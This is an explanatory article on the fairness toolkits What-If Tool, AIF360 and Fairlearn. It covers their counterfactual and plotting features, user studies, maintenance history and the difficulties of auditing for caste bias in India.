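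According to Google PAIR's *A Tour of the What-If Tool*, the tool always opens in its Datapoint Editor tab, which shows each record as a dot, or as a small picture if the data are images. Users can arrange and colour the dots by any feature or by the model's predictions. Plotting actual outcomes against predictions produces a confusion matrix. Clicking a dot opens its record. If the user loads two yes-or-no models, the editor starts with a scatter plot of one model's scores against the other's, where dots far from the diagonal are records on which the models disagree.

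Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the editor on the Adult census data with two models, a neural network and a simpler linear model, that predict whether a person has a high income. They pick a person for whom the linear model predicts a high income but the network, with a score of 0.336, doesn't. When they change the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 and rerun the models, the network's score rises to 0.991. Users can also copy a record before editing it, so they can easily compare several small changes with the original.

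A partial dependence plot repeats such an edit across a range of values. It holds the rest of the record fixed, gives one feature ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data, and plots the resulting scores. For a categorical feature such as education, it draws a column for each of the most common values. The tool can also average the scores over all records, so the user can check whether a pattern seen in one record holds in general.

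In the census example, the linear model's score rises steadily with capital gains, but the network gives people with small gains lower scores than people with none or with large ones. The default plot could miss this dip because it spreads ten points evenly across the data's full range, from 0 to about $100,000. The points are about $11,000 apart, so a dip around $3,000 can fall between the first two. Users can set a narrower range.

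The Features tab summarizes the data without using the model's predictions. It shows each feature's distribution, with the mean and standard deviation for numbers and the most frequent value for categories. Users can sort the features by how uneven they are or by how many values are zero or missing. In the census data, about 90% of the capital gains are zero, which helps explain the network's odd behaviour. Wexler and colleagues also mention a US government evaluation of software that classifies faces by gender. The evaluation used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. A chart of the countries might reveal that a group is missing from the data, which a fairness metric can't do.

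The Performance + Fairness tab shows the confusion matrices for each group side by side, along with the threshold sliders. In an early design, moving a threshold also rearranged the dots. Users found the constant movement confusing, so the designers removed the dots from this tab and kept the matrices and error curves.

### Finding the nearest person with a different result

The Datapoint Editor can also find the most similar person in the data who received a different prediction, which the tool calls a counterfactual. The user selects a record and turns on a switch, and the two records appear side by side with their differences in green. In the launch post, Wexler gives the example of a person whom a model predicts, with 73% confidence, to earn more than $50,000 a year. The most similar person predicted to earn less differs only slightly in age and has a different occupation.

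To measure similarity, the tool computes a gap for each feature and adds up the gaps:

- For a number, the gap is the absolute difference divided by the feature's standard deviation in the data.
- For a category, the gap is 0 if the two values match. Otherwise it is the probability that two records drawn from the data share a value for that feature.

Suppose a bank refused Ana a loan but gave loans to Beth, Carl and Dina. The standard deviation is $10,000 for income and 12 years for age. Half the applicants are women, so two random applicants have the same sex with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The applicants come from 20 equally large districts, so two random applicants share a district with probability 20 × 0.05² = 0.05.

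| | Income | Age | Sex | District | Sum of gaps | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (refused) | $40,000 | 34 | Woman | 7 | | |
| Beth | $44,500 | 34 | Woman | 7 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Carl | $40,000 | 34 | Man | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dina | $42,500 | 37 | Woman | 12 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.36 |

By default the tool picks Beth. Users can switch to straight-line distance (the L2 norm), which squares the gaps, adds them and takes the square root. This favours several small gaps over one larger one, so the tool then picks Dina.

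Carl is the most interesting applicant for a fairness check because he differs from Ana only in sex and got the loan. Neither setting finds him, because a difference in sex counts as much as a $5,000 difference in income. If 90% of applicants were men, a difference in sex would count as much as an $8,200 difference in income (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Differences in features with many values, such as district, count for very little.

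Users can get around this in two ways. They can change Ana's recorded sex and run the model again, which makes her record identical to Carl's and gets her the loan. Or, if they work in a notebook, they can supply their own distance function, as Google PAIR's *Find a Counterfactual* explains. A function that ignored sex would put Carl first, at a distance of zero. Users can also save the distance from Ana as a new feature and plot all the applicants by it, so they can see more than the nearest one.

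The search also works for models that don't give yes-or-no answers. According to Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a model has several classes, the neighbour can be in any other class. If a model predicts a number, the neighbour's prediction must differ by at least one standard deviation of the predictions, unless the user changes that threshold.

### Why this is not a causal counterfactual

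Wexler and colleagues take the word "counterfactual" from work by Wachter and two co-authors on explaining automated decisions. They note that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, uses it differently. A causal counterfactual is about the same person under changed circumstances, for example whether a woman who was refused a loan would have got it if she had been a man. A full answer has to include whatever else would have been different, perhaps her pay, her occupation and the gaps in her work history.

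Dina is another applicant who differs from Ana in three recorded features, so comparing them doesn't show which of those features changed the prediction. The user can find out by editing Ana's record one feature at a time, since the prediction depends only on the model's inputs. But the result describes only the model, not Ana's prospects, because moving to district 12 might also change her income.

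In the census example, the nearest person with a high predicted income was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had capital gains of $0, against $3,411 for the selected person. This comparison is easy to misread as advice to have smaller gains, but raising the selected person's gains to $20,000 also produced a high-income prediction. Both results are correct for this network because it gives its lowest scores to people with small but nonzero gains.

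Changing only the recorded sex or caste leaves its proxies unchanged. In the Adult data, a married man usually has the value "Husband" in the relationship column. If the user changes his sex to female, "Husband" stays, and the model scores a combination that hardly ever occurs in the data.

A model can also pass this kind of test and still put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use caste but takes 15 points off the score of anyone from a certain district. Of the applicants from a disadvantaged caste, 80% live there, compared with 10% of the others. Changing the caste field doesn't affect anyone's score, but applicants from the disadvantaged caste lose 12 points on average, while the others lose 1.5. If the prediction changes after such an edit, the model uses the attribute directly, but if it doesn't, the user still has to compare the groups.

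The What-If Tool can help somewhat with finding proxies. In a notebook, the user's prediction function can also return feature attributions, estimates of how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Google PAIR's *Exploring Attributions in the What-If Tool* describes a table of average attributions for each slice of the data. If the lender sliced its data by caste, district would probably stand out in one slice. Somebody would still have to decide whether the lender has a good reason to use district.

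### Two bugs and the Boston police

Wexler and colleagues report three case studies. In the first, a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 random test cases and a model that was already in production. The researcher edited some records by hand and then looked at the partial dependence plots. For one feature, which should have mattered a great deal, the plot was a flat line for every case. A bug that had gone unnoticed for some time was keeping the feature from reaching the model in production.

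The second case involved two versions of a model that predicts a health measurement from an earlier one. A software engineer saw that the first version's predictions were almost always higher than the second's. Plotting the training data showed that, in the first version's data only, the later measurement was nearly always higher than the earlier one. The code that prepared those data had swapped the two measurements. Ordinary error figures had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data. The error metrics in AIF360 and Fairlearn would have had the same problem, since they also rely on the recorded outcomes.

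In the third case, which is about fairness, a group of MIT students studied police stops in Boston using a public dataset of more than 150,000 records from 2011 to 2015. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether the police would search or frisk a person they had stopped. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place of the stop, and the officer's name. The students then used the What-If Tool to examine the model's predictions for cases outside its training data, especially those with scores close to 0.5.

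The students had expected age, gender and race to matter, and these did. They had not planned to look closely at the officers, but for many stops the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer and the date and time. They realized that a different officer was often enough to flip the prediction, and concluded that the officer was the most important input.

The search method makes this result look stronger than it is. A mismatch in a feature with many values adds almost nothing to the distance between two records. If 500 officers had each made the same number of stops, a different officer would add only 0.002, so the search would favour pairs that differ in the officer. Small changes can also easily flip a prediction when its score is close to 0.5. Changing the officer while keeping the date and time the same would be a better test. Even that would only show how the students' model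 behaves. Some officers may work in units whose task leads them to frisk more people, and the model could attribute that difference to the officer.

The students also compared racial groups under the equal opportunity setting. They found that white people had the greatest advantage and Hispanic people a slight one, while Black people had a slight disadvantage and Asian people a significant one. The paper doesn't give the size of each group, so it's hard to tell how much of this is noise. Another problem is that the "actual outcome" is only what the police did. A true positive is a person the police frisked, as the model predicted. Equal true positive rates would therefore mean that the model matches the police's decisions to frisk equally often for every group, even if the police had no good reason to frisk some of the people.

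Wexler and colleagues chose these cases to present their own tool, and they don't say how many users found nothing. Still, both bugs were real, and people familiar with the models had missed them. A few lines of code could have detected the unused feature, but nobody had a reason to check for it.

### AIF360's explainers and web demonstration

AIF360 explains its metrics rather than individual predictions. Its text explainer prints a metric's value with a short description, and covers about 50 metrics. The JSON explainer puts the same text in a format that other programs can read, and adds the metric's definition, its ideal value and the counts behind it. Bellamy and colleagues believed AIF360 was the first fairness toolkit to stress the need for explanations, but they called the explainers in the first release basic.

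An AIF360 example on nbviewer, a site that displays notebooks, applies both explainers to German Credit with men as the privileged group. Of the 310 women, 201 have good credit (64.8%), as do 499 of the 690 men (72.3%). The text explainer reports a mean difference of −0.0748 and describes it as the privileged rate minus the unprivileged rate, but it is actually the unprivileged rate minus the privileged rate. A reader who trusted the description would conclude that women had the better rate. The JSON output includes the same error, but also a correct description and the four counts, so a careful reader can spot the mistake.

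Bellamy and colleagues also outlined a more informative kind of explanation that locates the part of the data where a disparity is greatest. For example, they used police data from Connecticut to compare the rate at which officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers with the rate for white drivers. The ratio was higher in Hartford County than in Middlesex County, so their method would single out Hartford. They listed this and counterfactual explanations as possible later additions.

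AIF360's web demonstration is its most visual part. In early mock-ups, which overwhelmed testers, users had to choose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and a metric before seeing any results. In the simplified version, they only have to choose one of three datasets at the start. The site then charts five metrics for two protected attributes. After the user picks a correction algorithm, a second set of charts compares the results before and after correction.

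Testers also wanted to see which values count as fair, so the designers added a coloured range to each chart and moved the details into an overlay. These changes make the charts easier to read, but the coloured range encourages people to treat a cut-off as proof of fairness, which Fairlearn's guide warns against. The demonstration runs the real toolkit in the background, but it trains only logistic regressions. The project description on the Ecosyste.ms page *aif360* still directs newcomers to the demonstration.

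### Fairlearn's plots and its former dashboard

Fairlearn users create charts by writing code. Fairlearn's *Plotting* shows how a single command turns a MetricFrame into a set of bar charts, one for each metric, with a bar for each group. The example also charts the number of people in each group, so a reader can see whether an unusually high or low bar belongs to a small group. Another Fairlearn plotting function can add confidence intervals if the user has already computed them.

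A second kind of plot, drawn by `plot_model_comparison`, shows each model as a point, typically with a performance measure on one axis and a fairness metric on the other. Suppose a bank has three models. The first is 79% accurate with a gap of 20 points between groups, the second is 77% accurate with a gap of 5, and the third is 75% accurate with a gap of 8. The plot makes it easy to see that the third model is worse than the second on both measures, but the bank still has to decide whether the first model's extra 2 points of accuracy justify a gap 15 points wider than the second's.

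Fairlearn also used to have an interactive dashboard, FairlearnDashboard, which ran inside a Jupyter notebook and let users compare groups and models by clicking. Its inputs were people's groups, their actual outcomes and the predictions of one or more models. Because it received only the predictions and not the models themselves, users couldn't edit a person's record and get a new prediction, which the What-If Tool allows.

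Fairlearn removed its dashboard in version 0.7.0 and recommended MetricFrame's plots instead, though these cover only part of what the dashboard did. For the dashboard itself, Fairlearn directs users to a separate Microsoft project, responsible-ai-widgets. Microsoft's *Use Azure Machine Learning with the Fairlearn open-source package* loads a FairnessDashboard from that project, which takes the same three inputs. The successor is now part of a larger Microsoft collection, which has four visual widgets according to PyPI's *Responsible AI Toolbox*. Anyone following an old tutorial that uses the Fairlearn dashboard therefore needs a second package.

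### Exploration without a record

Fairlearn charts and AIF360 metrics are easy to reproduce by rerunning the code that produced them. In the What-If Tool, a finding may depend on a long series of clicks, edits and slider movements, and the tool has no export feature. Google PAIR advises people who want to share a chart to take a screenshot and annotate it, or to share the notebook. A notebook preserves the model, the data and the set-up, but a colleague who opens it still has to repeat those steps.

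Between October 2019 and September 2020, four threads on the What-If Tool's official forum were about getting results out of the tool. In one, a user named Kai wanted a table with the nearest counterfactual for every record in a dataset. Wexler replied that the tool unfortunately did not offer one. Such a table would have been valuable to the Boston students, who reported their finding in terms of "many" stops rather than a percentage.

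The lack of a record also makes it harder to correct for multiple comparisons. A script shows at least the comparisons in its final version, but someone who has clicked through many slices may not remember how many there were.

Exploration is still useful for finding problems. Very little evidence was enough to expose the two bugs, and the researcher and the engineer could confirm them in the code once they knew where to look. A claim that a model treats a group unfairly usually can't be confirmed by reading the code, so it needs a test that other people can run. For the Boston model, a short script could replace the officer in every held-out record with each of the other officers, keep everything else fixed, and report the share of predictions that change. The students could then do the same with race and compare the two figures.

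## What happens when practitioners use the toolkits

Most of the evidence on how people work with fairness toolkits comes from five studies published between 2021 and 2023. They cover AIF360 and Fairlearn better than the What-If Tool, and they tested versions that are now old. Since the start of 2022, Fairlearn has had seven releases, AIF360 three and the What-If Tool none.

### Who took part

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits, including AIF360 and the What-If Tool. They used a focus group to find out which toolkits people knew, then reviewed each toolkit's features. After that, they interviewed practitioners who had already dealt with fairness problems and ran an anonymous survey to check the results with more people.

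Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fairness in Practice*, put 20 machine-learning practitioners into a simulated scenario where they had to make critical decisions using fairness toolkits. They used participants' survey answers and interviews to write a rubric for judging toolkits. Deng and colleagues (2022) had industry practitioners think aloud while learning and using AIF360 and Fairlearn, a method that can catch moments of confusion that people forget by the time of an interview. They then used an online survey to see how far their findings applied to others.

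In *Fairkit-learn*, Johnson and Brun (2022) report a study in which 54 undergraduate and graduate students trained models and judged them for fairness and accuracy. The students did the same tasks with scikit-learn, AIF360 and fairkit-learn, which Johnson and Brun developed themselves.

The most detailed study is by Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* They interviewed 30 practitioners with 2 to 15 years of machine learning experience. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. All 30 received a notebook with hospital data and had to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would return within 30 days. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and did a similar task, so Balayn and colleagues could compare their work before and after the tutorial.

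Balayn and colleagues recruited 30 unpaid volunteers, some of them through the toolkits' own Discord and Slack channels. These participants were probably more interested in fairness than the average developer, so other developers may use the toolkits less carefully.

### Learning the toolkit and choosing a metric

Lee and Singh found that the toolkits were hard to learn and offered little guidance on choosing a metric. Thirunahari's slides on their paper also list a conflict between overloading users with information and oversimplifying complex results. The same conflict came up when IBM's testers tried AIF360's web demonstration.

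Balayn and colleagues counted the participants who used a toolkit uncritically, either by running every available metric without asking whether it suited the case or by accepting a model once some metric, often an arbitrary one, reached a certain value. Six of the ten newcomers to fairness work did this, as did four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the eleven with the most. The pattern is plausible, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between newcomers and the most experienced group would still occur about 8% of the time.

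Running all of AIF360's metrics without knowing what they mean is risky. With the bank's model from the earlier examples, someone could pick the average predictive value difference, which is close to zero, and call the model fair despite the gap in true positive rates.

How participants had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than how long they had worked on it. The ten who had discussed it with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines all chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from code, and seven of the ten newcomers, looked at all the metrics without considering what they meant. Four participants had come across toolkits in classes on machine-learning ethics but still didn't raise any possible harms during the interview.

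General experience also helped. Three people with no background in fairness compared the hospital model's results across groups of patients unprompted, without knowing the term "equalised odds".

Balayn and colleagues also found that the terms "bias", "sensitive feature" and "protected attribute" confused some participants. One took "bias" to mean the measurement error of a particular medical instrument. That is a correct use of the word in statistics, but someone who reads AIF360's documentation with that meaning in mind will misunderstand most of it.

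### Fitting the toolkit into existing work

Lee and Singh's participants found it hard to add a toolkit to an existing pipeline (the chain of programs that prepares data, trains a model and puts it to use) or to adapt one to an unusual case. The toolkits also covered only part of the pipeline.

According to Balayn and colleagues, earlier interview studies found that practitioners often changed their modelling task inappropriately to fit the tool. For example, a hospital may want to predict how many days patients will stay, but the analyst's chosen fairness metric works only for yes-or-no predictions. The analyst could use the metric by predicting whether a patient will stay more than seven days, but the model would then no longer distinguish an eight-day stay from a thirty-day one.

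In the study by Balayn and colleagues, some participants said they chose AIF360 because it was compatible with their existing code, and others said the same of Fairlearn. Many knew only one of the two toolkits, so their answers show that compatibility matters to users but not which toolkit is more compatible. Participants also mentioned documentation, ease of learning, range of functions and frequency of maintenance.

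Some participants used methods from elsewhere or designed their own when their toolkit lacked something they needed. Balayn and colleagues worry that beginners who know fairness only through one toolkit will settle for a poor metric or correction because it is the one available.

### Explaining results to colleagues

Lee and Singh also found that practitioners needed help explaining results to people without technical training. Richardson and colleagues similarly concluded that toolkits needed to present fairness results much better.

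Yet experienced users in Balayn and colleagues' study said they used toolkits partly to communicate with others. One participant said the toolkit helped business colleagues who can't code get started with the subject. A chart can start a conversation even if someone still has to explain it. For example, a manager who sees "statistical parity difference: −0.20" needs someone to explain that 50% of one group and 30% of the other got loans.

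The studies also suggest that practitioners need help from experts in the field where the model will be used. Deng and colleagues' participants recognised the limits of their own knowledge and wanted this help.

### Whether toolkits lead to better decisions

Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers in Balayn and colleagues' study did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed unfairness in their models' outputs, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and considered corrections. This change can't be attributed to the toolkit alone, because by the second task the newcomers had also spent an hour or more with a researcher who asked them about harms. Some said the conversation had taught them more than the software. To separate the two effects, a study would need another group that had the conversation without the toolkit.

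The change was also narrow. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits made people think more or less about harms outside the model's outputs, such as whether the hospital should use the model at all or whether the data invaded patients' privacy. Several participants worried that a toolkit could lead people to treat fairness as a box to tick. Another said a toolkit's greatest benefit was making people realise how difficult fairness is.

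Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference in how AIF360 and Fairlearn users thought about harms. This is disappointing for Fairlearn, whose makers strongly emphasize social context. However, the sample is small, and the newcomers learned from a tutorial, not from Fairlearn's user guide. Participants became more critical after gaining practical experience and exploring a toolkit's guidance further, so Fairlearn's approach may mainly help users who read its guidance in depth.

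Johnson and Brun did find that students chose fairer and more accurate models with fairkit-learn than with AIF360 or scikit-learn. Fairkit-learn uses AIF360's own metrics and corrections, so the advantage must come from what it adds, an automatic search through many models and a chart of the best ones. In their example with the COMPAS data, the search trains about 80 models and keeps seven. Among those seven, a fairer model is always less accurate. The chart shows, for instance, that accepting 63% accuracy instead of 68% could raise the disparate impact ratio from 45% to 69%.

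An AIF360 user could write the same search by hand, but the students' results suggest that many users won't. On the study's website, Johnson, Bartola and colleagues advertise models "up to 67% more fair" than the models people are likely to train with scikit-learn. That figure is a maximum, and the baseline is weak because scikit-learn has no built-in fairness metrics. The comparison with AIF360 is more informative, though the participants were students and the tasks suited fairkit-learn's strengths.

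The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Johnson and Brun scored the models that people chose, while Balayn and colleagues examined how people reasoned. A tool can lead users to choose a model with better scores without helping them judge whether the scores measure the right thing. That judgement matters more because toolkits had a very strong influence on users' decisions, as Richardson and colleagues found. Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms".

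Employers also affect what practitioners do. Participants told Balayn and colleagues that to investigate harms they needed time, money and recognition from their organisations, none of which a toolkit can provide.

### What later releases have changed

Balayn and colleagues recruited their participants between April and June 2022, when the newest versions were Fairlearn 0.7.0 and AIF360 0.4.0, both from 2021, according to the release lists on piwheels, a site that hosts Python packages. Later versions address some of the complaints. AIF360 can now compare several groups without pooling them, and Fairlearn now provides confidence intervals and a tolerance for small gaps. AIF360 0.6.1 also added a detector called FACTS, according to its release notes (AIF360, 2024). FACTS uses counterfactuals to compare how hard it is for different subgroups to get a favourable result.

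The learning burden is harder to reduce, and new functions can add to it. Fairlearn's guide now explains which assumptions support which metric, which addresses Lee and Singh's complaint about guidance more directly than any new function does. But Fairlearn still has no automated tool to help users choose a correction algorithm, so they must rely on documentation and examples.

AIF360's newer interface makes the toolkit easier to combine with scikit-learn, but coverage of the rest of the pipeline has improved less. Fairlearn's team advise users to monitor models after deployment for changes in the data on vulnerable groups and in how people use the system. They also say it may be better to intervene in data collection or monitoring than in training. Fairlearn's functions mainly assess and correct models, so users have to build most of the data collection and monitoring process themselves.

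Practitioners probably now find it harder to communicate with non-technical colleagues. Fairlearn dropped its clickable dashboard in July 2021, and the What-If Tool had its last release three months later. A data scientist can still show colleagues a bar chart from Fairlearn, but a manager who wants to move a threshold and see the effect has fewer maintained tools to choose from.

### Which toolkits are still maintained

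A toolkit that nobody updates becomes harder to use even if its formulas are correct. For example, NumPy, the library that many Python programs use for calculations, removed `np.float`, so any program that still used it failed with newer versions of NumPy. AIF360's maintainers fixed this in version 0.6.1, but users of a package without active maintainers would have to fix it themselves or keep an old version of NumPy.

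| | AIF360 | Fairlearn | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases from January 2022 to June 2026 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Latest release | 0.6.1, 8 April 2024 | 0.14.0, 8 June 2026 | 1.8.1, 12 October 2021 |
| Latest recorded change to the code repository | November 2025 | June 2026 or later | November 2025 |

Fairlearn has had at least one release every year since 2018, and the longest gap between releases since 2022 was about ten months. The current version requires Python 3.11 or later, so organisations with older systems may have to stay on an earlier release.

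AIF360 is harder to classify. By June 2026 it had gone 26 months without a release, and its longest previous gap was 18 months. But some work continued after that last release, in April 2024. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360*, a page that helps volunteers find open-source work, records a change to the repository on 13 November 2025. People who install AIF360 in the usual way still get the April 2024 version and won't get later changes until there is a new release.

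Unfinished work has also accumulated. In February 2025, RepositoryStats counted 149 open issues (bug reports and requests), 104 closed issues, and 56 proposed code changes awaiting a decision. The backlog had hardly grown by December. Good First Issue then showed 210 open issues, but GitHub's counter normally includes proposed changes, so the comparable figure for February is 205.

Development of the What-If Tool has effectively stopped. RepositoryStats lists only three releases and six recent changes to the main code, compared with 96 for AIF360 since January 2022. The repository has not been archived as read-only on GitHub, and Ecosyste.ms gave 11 September 2024 as the date of its last change. A copy of Google PAIR's GitHub page from December 2025 shows a later update, on 27 November 2025. Another PAIR repository has the same date, so this may have been routine maintenance, and it did not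 lead to a new release.

Google's pages contradict each other about whether TensorBoard still opens the What-If Tool. In 2020 the team moved the tool into a separate package, `tensorboard-plugin-wit`, and a post on the tool's forum promised that TensorBoard users would notice no change. PyPI's *What-If Tool TensorBoard Plugin* page still says that TensorBoard depends on this package, and TensorFlow's documentation still describes TensorBoard as a way to open the tool. But the notes for version 2.12.3 in TensorBoard's *Releases* say that it redirects users of the plugin to another Google program, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT). An incompatibility with protobuf, a library for storing and exchanging data, led to the change. Anyone who follows the old instructions with a current TensorBoard should therefore expect LIT. To use the What-If Tool itself, they need a notebook and probably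 older versions of other packages.

### The Learning Interpretability Tool as a successor

LIT, also from Google PAIR, is an interactive interface for examining the behaviour of models from different machine-learning frameworks. TensorBoard's release notes list it as "supported", unlike the What-If Tool. PAIR's GitHub page shows an update to LIT on 1 December 2025. LIT has about 3,600 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) there, while the What-If Tool has fewer than 1,000. LIT's instructions also offer ready-made software images that run on specialised chips and make it easier to examine large language models.

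This makes LIT the natural successor for people who used the What-If Tool to explore and debug models. It is less clearly a replacement for those who used it for fairness work. Google PAIR's *Tools & Platforms* page describes LIT as a tool for interpretability and debugging, and mentions fairness only in connection with another program, which is for investigating datasets. A bank that relied on the What-If Tool's sliders to compare thresholds for different groups should check that LIT can do the same before switching.

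Other maintained toolkits can measure gaps between groups. Fairlearn's comparison lists 2026 releases for Aequitas, an auditing toolkit, and Google's Fairness Indicators. Neither is a direct substitute for editing one applicant's record and watching the prediction change.

### How other fairness projects have fared

The What-If Tool's last release came three years and one month after its launch, and it is common for fairness projects to become inactive this early. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, searched GitHub for fairness software and used a statistical model to classify each project's level of maintenance. They found that 32.2% of the projects were active, 62.7% were inactive and 5.1% were archived as read-only, and that 53% became inactive within their first three years.

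The sample size is unclear. The abstract gives 50 projects, while the main text gives 61 in some places and 62 in another. The percentages fit a total of 59, with 19 active, 37 inactive and 3 archived. None of these totals would change the conclusion that most of the projects are inactive. The search method may matter more, because it kept only the top ten results for each keyword and probably missed many obscure projects. If obscure projects are abandoned more often, the true share of inactive projects is higher.

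Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, also found that 32% of 62 projects were active. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the two teams overlap and collected their projects in much the same way. Their paper is more useful for what the software does:

| Feature | Projects out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Measures bias only | 30 |
| Also reduces bias | 32 |
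| Supports classification | 52 |
| Supports regression | 34 |
| Supports language models or other text models | 10 |

About two thirds of the projects in the field are not maintained, and few projects, maintained or not, support language models. Newer software is starting to support them. Mim, Vares and colleagues found that activity rose sharply in 2023 and 2024 in some industry projects for testing language models, such as LangTest.

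They found the steadiest activity in projects from industry and other non-academic organisations. AIF360 and Fairlearn both fit this description and kept attracting new stars between 2019 and 2024, while interest in the What-If Tool peaked early and then declined. However, stars measure attention rather than use, because a company can star a toolkit without running it.

The What-If Tool did not keep going despite Google's backing, so a well-known owner is not enough to sustain a project. A broader group of contributors may help. Active projects had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones, a statistically significant difference, but it is uncertain whether the contributors kept them active, because active projects also attract contributors. Owners of inactive projects made, if anything, more changes than owners of active ones, which suggests that many inactive projects depended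 on one person who eventually stopped contributing.

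## Assumptions about law and society, tested in India

A well-maintained toolkit can still suit one country better than another. Any fairness check makes assumptions about the society that produced the data and about the law that applies to the decision. AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool make four such assumptions, to different degrees:

| Assumption | AIF360 | Fairlearn | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
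| Users know the relevant groups and have recorded them | Strong | Strong | Moderate: comparing groups needs a column for them, but editing one record does not |
| One group is historically privileged | Strong in the basic metrics; newer functions avoid it | None | None |
| The data describe all groups about equally well | Strong | Strong, though the guide warns about it | Strong, though the Features tab can reveal a missing group |
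| A numerical gap corresponds to something the law recognises | Moderate: legal names, and a bound of 0.8 in tutorials | Rejected in the guide | Weak: no bound |

India is a difficult case for all four. Caste is an inherited, ranked identity that has traditionally governed whom people marry and what work they do. Dalits, whom other castes once treated as "untouchable", make up about 17% of the population. Adivasis, the indigenous peoples, make up about 8%.

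Much of the evidence comes from *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021). All five authors worked for Google, which also made the What-If Tool. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for 10 to 30 years. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists, and 24 lived in India. The team also analysed news reports, policy documents and AI systems in use. They didn't test the three toolkits or measure any model's errors, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong in India than of how often it does.

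### Groups that nobody has recorded

Sambasivan and colleagues list seven axes of disadvantage, with features that can act as proxies for each:

| Axis | Share of the population | Some proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | Dalits 17%, Adivasis 8%, Other Backward Classes 40% | Surname, occupation, neighbourhood, language |
| Gender | Women 48.5% | Name, type of work, distance travelled from home |
| Religion | Hindus 80%, Muslims 14%, others 6% | Name, neighbourhood, spending, clothing |
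| Disability | At least 5–8% | Speech, movement, use of assistive devices |
| Class | 30% below the poverty line | Language, literacy, type of phone |
| Gender identity and sexual orientation | No official figures | Declared gender, name |
| Ethnicity | People from the North-East 4% | Facial features, mother tongue, home state |

"Other Backward Classes" is the official term for a large set of disadvantaged castes that rank above Dalits. All three toolkits can group people by any of these attributes if the data contain them.

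These categories are still broad. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on 85 narrower identities: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. This list is still partial, since India recognises more than 730 tribes. Combining the listed castes, religions and regional groups gives 24 × 12 × 30 = 8,640 combinations. Fairlearn's MetricFrame would accept them all, but a dataset of a million people would average only 116 people per combination.

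Caste is often missing from the data. Since 1951 India's census has recorded who belongs to a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe, the legal categories that cover most Dalits and Adivasis, but not anyone else's caste. In 2025 the government announced that the next census would record caste for everyone. Researchers will then have better totals, but a bank still won't be able to tell from the census which of its applicants are Dalits. The people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed said that figures on jobs, education and imprisonment by subgroup were not available to the public.

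Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that no AI system in use in India has performance figures by caste. They add that collecting people's castes for an audit creates a risk that the data will be misused. Postal codes, colleges and occupations can still act as proxies for caste even if a bank deletes surnames.

An auditor can use the same proxies to look for a gap, but wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. Suppose two groups of applicants are the same size, and a bank approves 50% of the dominant-caste applicants and 30% of the Dalit applicants, a ratio of 0.60. The auditor guesses caste from surnames and gets 30% of each group wrong, with errors unrelated to who gets a loan. The approval rate is then 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 = 36% for the people labelled Dalit and 44% for the others. The measured gap is 8 points instead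 of 20, and the ratio is 0.82.

It is hard to guess a person's group from proxies in India. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that India has no large public dataset of names like those the US government publishes. Postal areas often contain both slums and expensive houses, so they reveal less than American ones. The meaning of a proxy may also vary within the country. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, while in a village its owner is "the richest in town".

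Darapaneni and colleagues suggest ways to audit for caste bias without recording anyone's caste, such as comparing areas. Suppose a bank approves 48% of applicants in districts where 10% of applicants are Dalits, and 38% in districts where 60% are. If approval depends only on caste, a straight line through these points gives approval rates of 50% for other castes and 30% for Dalits. But the bank could get the same figures by treating everyone in a district alike and approving a smaller share of applicants in poorer districts. The comparison can show that Dalits are more exposed to refusals, but not that the bank treats them differently from their neighbours.

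They also suggest submitting invented applicants who differ only in surname. The What-If Tool suits this test because a user can copy a record, change the surname and get a new prediction. Identical scores wouldn't show that the model is fair, though, because it could still penalise applicants from districts where many Dalits live.

With language models, testers can write a person's identity into the prompt, so they don't need caste records. Nawale and colleagues did this with 20,000 scenario templates, such as a scholarship board choosing between two candidates from different communities. They found strong negative bias against marginalised groups, including Dalits. This method doesn't help a bank test an existing model that uses income and repayment history.

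### What privacy law implies

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for sensitive data such as caste, although an earlier bill did. Unless an exception applies, an organisation needs consent to use personal data for a stated purpose, and the consent covers only the data necessary for that purpose. A bank that wants applicants' castes for a fairness audit should therefore ask for them and explain why. Some applicants will refuse, and if Dalits refuse more often because they fear discrimination, the audit will have less data on the group it most needs to cover. Guessing caste from surnames probably doesn't avoid the law, because the Act applies to any data about an identifiable person.

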